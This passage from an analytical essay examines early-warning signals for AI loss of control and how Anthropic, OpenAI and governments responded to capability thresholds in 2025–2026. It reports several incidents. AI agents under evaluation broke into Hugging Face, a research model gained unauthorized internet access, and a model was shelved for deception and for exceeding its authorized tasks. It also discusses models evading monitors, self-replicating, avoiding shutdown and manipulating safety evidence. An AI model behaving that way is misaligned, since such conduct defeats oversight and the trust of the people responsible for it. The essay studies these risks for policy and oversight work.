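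The predictor and outcome also overlap, because the score includes a measure of evasion and a case counts as a failure only if the model evades the monitor. Most importantly for a warning line, the study compares models at a single point in time. It can rank them by risk, but it does not establish what score would mean loss of control was near.

### Models that only their developers can see

Outsiders usually learn what a model can do some time after its developer does. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic held them back because, in the wrong hands, Mythos could have found unknown security flaws in essentially all major software. Anthropic first gave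 it to selected companies, which used it to repair their own systems.

The delay gave defenders time, and Anthropic could still have deleted the models. A warning is therefore most valuable before release, but that is also when the fewest people can see it. If a government had learned of new abilities only at general release, a four-month delay would have lengthened its response time from 12 months to 16. In the trigger example, that lowers the trigger from 100 hours to 50 if ability doubles every 4 months, and from 12.5 hours to about 3 if it doubles every 2 months.

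Some models never reach the public. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed one called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. A rule that requires tests before release would not apply to such a model, even if the developer used it every day to build its successor.

In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading laboratories. He also defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment, arguing that the details could show others how to go faster.

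That is a fair reason not to publish everything, but it does not justify keeping the details from a regulator, who could receive them in confidence. Warnings have to reach somebody with the power to stop the developer.

### Early-warning signals in tipping-point science

Scientists who study lakes, forests and the climate have a theory of how to detect an approaching tipping point without knowing where it is. A stable system returns to its usual state after a disturbance, like a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Some systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, as the marble would if the bowl became flatter. Scientists call this critical slowing down.

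In the simplest model, a disturbance shrinks over time t in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is the recovery rate. Under constant small random shocks of strength σ, two measurements taken a time Δ apart have a correlation of e^(−λΔ), and their variance is σ²/(2λ). As the system nears the tipping point, λ approaches zero, so the correlation and variance should both rise. If λ falls from 0.7 to 0.35 a year, the correlation between one year and the next rises from about 0.5 to 0.7, and the variance doubles.

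These quantities are hard to estimate because the records are short and noisy. Suppose scientists raise an alarm whenever the estimated correlation exceeds 0.65. The table gives approximate error rates calculated for this model when the true correlation is 0.5 in a safe system and 0.7 in an endangered one.

| Number of yearly measurements | False alarms in safe systems | Missed alarms in endangered systems |
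|---|---|---|
| 12 | 27% | 40% |
| 50 | 11% | 31% |
| 200 | 1% | 16% |

These rates are optimistic because they assume that the model is right and that nothing else changes. Real records contain trends and gaps, and the shocks can get stronger. A run of stormy years would increase the variance of a lake's measurements even if the lake recovered just as quickly as before.

Machine learning may warn of tipping points better than variance and correlation do. Global Tipping Points (2023), a scientific assessment, describes neural networks that outperformed both statistics on a range of real and simulated cases. Researchers can train such networks on plentiful simulated data because very different systems slow down in similar ways before they tip. Some of the networks could also infer what kind of shift was coming.

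Some shifts give no such signal, even with perfect records. A large shock can knock a system into a new state while it still recovers well from small ones, just as a hard enough push sends a marble out of a deep bowl. Conditions can also change so fast that the system passes its threshold before slower recovery shows up in the data. The slowing may also occur in something nobody is measuring.

Very little of this carries over to AI capabilities. New models keep getting more capable rather than returning to a resting level after disturbances, so there is no recovery rate to measure. A developer also releases too few models for the statistics to work, and there is no set of known losses of control to train a network on. Huang and colleagues' simulations are a substitute, but nobody knows how closely they resemble real losses of control.

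The theory fits institutions better than AI models. As a society came to depend on AI, hospitals might take longer to resume normal work after each outage, or governments might take longer to correct each bad automated decision. Lengthening recovery times could be an early sign of gradual disempowerment, although detecting the trend would take years of comparable records. The theory's warning about missing signals still applies. Some routes to the threshold produce no signal, so the absence of one is weak evidence of safety.

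### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Even clear evidence may not lead anyone to act. Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

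Yudkowsky's explanation is that people do not want to look panicky, so they try to appear calm while checking how the others react, and everyone sees a room full of calm people. A fire alarm solves this, even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

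"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that there will be signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but no clear signal that it is about to arrive. Even the people who build a technology can fail to see it coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Outsiders are less likely to see it coming, because the timing depends on what the best-informed project knows.

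Critics can also dispute each sign. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. After every new achievement, critics can say that the task was easier than it had seemed. Yudkowsky concludes that people who wait for an undeniable sign will wait until it is too late, and that they should start work now.

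He chose his historical cases because the forecasts were wrong. As he admits, people also said that flight was decades away when it really was. The cases therefore show that confident experts can miss something close at hand, but not how often they do. One commenter compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. However many rolls have gone by, the expected wait is still 20 more, even just before the roll that succeeds. So a forecast of "decades away" that never changes is no sign that there is plenty of time. AI progress is easier to track than the die, because measures such as the length of tasks AI can complete do change, although they cannot show where the line is.

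Another commenter thought the missing alarm could be created. People leave a building when the fire bell rings because they have practiced since childhood, so responding to AI may also take practice. Governments could choose a somewhat arbitrary AI achievement in advance and rehearse what to do when it happens. A published warning line with an agreed response would be an alarm of this kind. The idea fits Yudkowsky's account, since an alarm does not need to be strong evidence as long as everyone has agreed to act on it. But people who dislike the response can dispute the measurement or the choice of threshold.

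Social pressure has also turned out to be less fixed than the essay suggests. In October 2026, after several safety researchers had resigned in protest, Zvi described in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* a "preference cascade" toward slowing down, in which each person who speaks out makes it easier for the next. So people can come to share a sense of alarm without one event that triggers it. However, Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant very late, and nobody can yet tell whether it is already late.

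A warning sign that everyone sees can also encourage the wrong response. *Measuring is not enough anymore* gives the example of METR's graph of task lengths, which many people in AI safety regard as a warning. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia described this trend as the one exponential curve to bet on. The post infers that the graph probably increased investment in AI. This causal link is a guess, but investors plainly did not treat the graph as a reason to stop.

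### Warning shots

People who doubt that test scores will ever persuade governments often hope for a warning shot, an incident alarming enough to change policy but small enough to survive. Some AI safety researchers argued in 2024 that this may not work, because people could pass the point of no return contentedly, without realizing it. A warning shot is useful only if it happens before then, and the most convincing incidents may happen later.

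By one demanding standard, a warning sign is "convincing" only if it makes more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. One researcher, when asked what would change his mind, said an AI system taking control of a data center. His interviewers, who had set this standard, thought it would probably be too late by then. In general, the more capable a system has to be to cause a persuasive incident, the less time is likely to remain afterwards.

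They also cite a forecasting study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, which brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. Skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. If evaluators found an AI system that could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown, the skeptics would raise their estimate to 1%. If a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage, they would raise it only to 0.25%.

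It seems strange that a test result should count for more than 100,000 deaths would. One explanation is that the skeptics expected a disaster to provoke strict controls, which would lower the risk again. People who make the warning-shot argument doubt that such controls would follow, and ask whether governments prepared for the next pandemic after Covid. But the explanation is at least coherent, because a forecast of catastrophe includes how people will respond. The 0.25% therefore does not have to mean that the skeptics would be unconcerned by the deaths.

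Others are more hopeful that a good warning shot could come in time. If a developer clearly caught a model defeating security measures to copy out its own weights, the incident would show both ability and misalignment, possibly before the model had done lasting harm. A model that occasionally writes insecure code, or talks about escape when prompted, would persuade far fewer people. Researchers could also stage demonstrations and ask officials to agree beforehand that a particular result would require action. A less dramatic event would then be enough to prompt action, leaving more time to respond.

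On the pessimistic view, a warning shot may only move people from one false hope to another. After an incident, a government might decide that the developer had used the wrong safeguard and that the next one will work. That conclusion would sometimes be right, which makes it hard to tell when it is wrong.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which people stopped, is the best evidence so far that a warning shot can come early enough. But a more capable system might have avoided detection, and a society that gradually handed its decisions to AI might never have an incident to react to.

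## What developers and governments have done when warnings came

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI acted several times on signs that a model might be dangerous. They did so under rules they had written themselves, and more than once they changed those rules shortly before or after a model triggered them.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which none of its earlier models had needed. Anthropic's tests suggested that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. The company had not confirmed this but could no longer rule it out.

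Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's main safety policy, at the time allowed it to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic could not be confident that this model was far enough below the threshold, so it met the second condition and released the model with the safeguards in place. This is roughly how a warning line should work, because the company could manage the response and did not wait for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

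However, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of ASL-3 eight days before the release. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

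Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, and the tests that would give warning of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out on the day of the release that the warning tests were missing. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. That is true, but thresholds give no warning without tests. The Next Web later reported that the new filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

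### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and gave to a limited number of its staff. It reports that the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write better tests. The warning came from watching the model at work and did not involve a threshold.

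A more serious case followed within weeks. AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, and on 7 August OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause model development at that level while it worked out further safeguards.

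OpenAI's response was narrower. As it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then allowed jobs to resume one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead. Some training of Astra itself continued under tighter security.

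OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it watches, and says that the security changes caused great cost and delay. It is hard to say whether the company kept its commitment, because a rule about models that *are* Critical leaves open what to do about one that *may* be. A partial pause is a defensible response to preliminary evidence, but a company that wanted to soften the rule the first time it mattered might do the same. On the day it announced the pause, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates back to 2023.

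Anthropic did not pause that summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company cited its 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. METR later agreed that the risk was probably low, but did not base that judgment mainly on those safeguards.

OpenAI's August measures included stronger isolation from the internet, but on 20 September, 33 days after announcing them, the company had to stop again because a research model had gained limited internet access. This time it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it has since built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

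Those 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. In the procedure OpenAI described in August, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something. Staff then have 30 minutes to decide whether the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the activity. The fast halt is useful, but it shortens what was probably already the shortest part of the response. If those limits still apply, raising the alert and deciding what to do can take about a hundred times as long as stopping.

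At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI found the problem in testing, before customers had the model, and gave up the launch because of it. About seven weeks later it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. But shelving a release does not take a model off the developer's own computers, and the Hugging Face break-in started from a model under evaluation.

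### Anthropic's threshold for AI-run research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have been, or two years of progress in one, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power together normally give a 9-fold improvement in a year, the doubled rate would give an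 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

The signs had been building up for most of the year.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic says it is getting harder to rule out an earlier version of the threshold |
| 8 May | METR finds that Anthropic's February risk report does not adequately support its conclusion on automated research |
| 15 July | Cutoff for the models in the next risk report, which METR later thinks may already have crossed the threshold |
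| August | Anthropic reports a speedup of less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice an acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

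In its May review, METR (2026) objected in particular to Anthropic's use of a staff survey, which it thought gave little evidence about the risk because of its small sample and question wording. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97, just under 2, from the private version of the August report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed the line.

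METR's assessment of 5 November drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of general ability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speedup. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

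The philosopher Toby Ord reasonably objects to the index figure because Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to give a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he gets a speedup of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were only the evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, and not METR's main evidence. Both can be right, which leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment more than is desirable.

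Even METR's central estimate would not clearly meet the threshold by observation, because the policy compares progress with what it would have been without AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI has sped progress up by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67. On this simple reading, the total speedup would have to reach about 2.7 before AI alone had doubled the pace, which is toward the top of METR's overall interval of 1.3 to 3.

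This may explain why Anthropic based its statement on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Acting on an expectation is the right way to use a warning line, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not identify the future models or give a figure for the acceleration in its filing, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share.

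If the July models did cross the line, Anthropic took 118 days to say so. In that time it finished training at least two more internal models.

### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy contains these plans for that point:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for threats, including misbehavior by staff and by AI systems
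- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish reports on all of this, with at least one external review

The policy also has a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. It says a developer should make a strong case that neither attackers backed by leading states nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Because AI systems may by then be doing much of the safety analysis, the developer should also consider whether they have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

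These are sensible measures, and several would be worth having well before the threshold. Anthropic meant to have the first list in place by the time it reached the threshold, but as Rodriguez notes, in its November statement it said only that it was evaluating the implications. A few days earlier, in a statement that ETV Bharat quotes, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, had promised to publish a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy and what new steps it was taking.

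Anthropic took its most costly step outside the policy. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve alignment and the protection of model weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

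### Why these cases are a weak test

The cases do show that companies can slow down before a disaster forces them to. Anthropic acted on a mere possibility in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August 2026. Both gave up something of commercial value. Responses that a single company could carry out alone usually took days or weeks.

But none of the responses was very large. OpenAI's complete pauses each lasted about two weeks or less, and Anthropic's six-week delay is the longest postponement of training with a stated end. Both companies kept their models, their staff and their place near the front of the industry. No company has yet had to decide whether to abandon a model for good, or to stop for two years while a rival goes ahead, and one that accepts a two-week pause might still refuse to do either.

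The dangers were also at an early stage. In every case the developer could still cut off or delete the model, so these cases don't show whether people can act when little time is left. It is also impossible to tell how much good the pauses did, because OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic did not, and neither suffered a catastrophe. The list includes only cases that companies disclosed or journalists uncovered, so warnings that a company quietly ignored would be missing.

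### Which thresholds require a halt

Company policies differ on what must happen after a model crosses a capability threshold. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels.

| Developer | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Safeguards before release |
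| OpenAI | Critical | Pause development until further safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic training in making chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic | AI-accelerated research | The five plans above, with no halt |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Safety case before release |

Only OpenAI's Critical level works as a red line, and OpenAI is rewriting the document that contains it. The new version could be stricter. OpenAI says it wants the document to cover training as well as deployment, which would be an improvement because the company's most worrying incident happened before any release.

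Anthropic's policy has moved away from halts over several revisions. The first version required tests to give warning while a model was still well short of the next threshold, with a safety buffer of six times the effective computing power. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had not designed one set of tests to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. The same revision lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. If ability doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months, compared with 1.7-fold in three.

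The largest change came in February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out its research threshold. The new version of its policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Since April, the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause when it thinks this appropriate, but this provision does not require it to do so.

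The timing is weak evidence of a motive, though it looks bad. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year. He adds that the policy had always let Anthropic revise its key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, and that the company was responsible for giving people a firmer impression. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company will not keep. That seems right, but a company's admission that it may not stop does not replace a rule that makes it stop.

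Smaller revisions changed the research threshold itself. The February wording could have meant doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic chose the pace of progress. It said this did not significantly change the policy's substance. Yet by October, staff using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports are probably far too high, but if the threshold had meant productivity, Anthropic would have had great difficulty denying that it had crossed it months earlier. By November the policy had added a comparison with the fastest sustained pace of progress Anthropic had seen without significant AI help. If progress has to be double both this pace and the earlier baseline, the threshold has become harder to meet.

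*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems across the industry. It scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most of them could do much better by adopting practices already in use.

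Three of the weak points directly affect early action. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final say. For loss of control, the companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, so a low score does not prove careless practice. OpenAI acted better than its vague wording suggested when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic's unfiltered contractor conversations were worse than its policy implied. The assessment predates the 2026 revisions, but its main finding still holds for Anthropic, because an outsider who had read the current policy on 9 November could not have predicted what the company would do on 11 November.

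Governments have begun to build on these frameworks, which have shaped California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation is about eight minutes of revenue. A law that punishes companies only for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. The EU Code, which requires a safety margin, is less open to this because a public body sets part of the standard.

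### Calls for common red lines

If stopping alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, the obvious remedy is a limit that applies to all companies. Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on enforceable limits of this kind by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

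Critics object that the campaign's example red lines lack clear triggers. One would ban AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately, but nobody has defined "immediately," so it is unclear whether OpenAI's halt system would qualify. It works within 35 seconds of an order, but only on OpenAI's own computers, and the halt could come an hour after the first sign of trouble. Another example, a ban on self-replication without human authorization, is easier to measure, though testers would still have to decide which steps count and how often a model must succeed at them.

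The vagueness is understandable, since two hundred people with different expertise can agree on a principle far more easily than on a test score, and the campaign wanted governments to work out the details. But those details determine whether anyone has to stop. The Athens Roundtable, whose participants judged red lines necessary in seven domains, has worked on thresholds that regulators could measure. Progress will probably be uneven, because imperfect tests already exist for weapons assistance and cyberattacks, while a measurable limit for harm to human rights or justice would need a different kind of evidence.

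The campaign's deadline is less than four weeks away, and the United States, which has the most leading developers, has shown little interest in meeting it. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves, according to ETV Bharat.

### The pacing letter and Amodei's plan

Pressure has also come from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down but set no date for doing so, so their request resembles the off switch that Barnett and Scher proposed. Axios noted that the companies had settled on "pacing" as a milder word, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

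On 12 September, Amodei went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Zvi read the investment documents that Anthropic filed the following month and concluded that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would take the other steps to slow down only if other developers did too. The six-week delay in November is a partial exception. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

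His essay that month, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", sets out what a law should contain. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Outside bodies would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Regulators could block training as well as releases. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

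If each model helps to build its successor, the wait is well placed because it gives people time to examine the first before it influences the second. But 60 to 90 days may be too short. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 77 days. A 60-day wait would have ended before METR finished, and a 90-day wait would have left less than two weeks to act on what it found. Evaluators already working inside the company could be quicker. Even so, a wait of this length gives one company time for tests and repairs, but would do little for responses that need new research or an agreement between states.

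David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies get rules written in their favor. The criticism has some merit. If every developer has to wait equally long, the leaders keep their lead, and audits take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a large one's. Anthropic also has a lot of money at stake in staying ahead.

Much of the plan would nevertheless restrict Anthropic most. By its own account, it is the company that has met a threshold for AI-accelerated research, so a limit on that research would apply to it early, and a regulator would gain the power to stop its next training run. A law could also exempt developers far from the frontier, which would address most of the concern about newcomers. Sacks's charge is a good reason to keep Anthropic from drafting the rules, but it doesn't weaken the argument for a wait, which would be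 just as strong or weak if a company with nothing to gain had proposed it.
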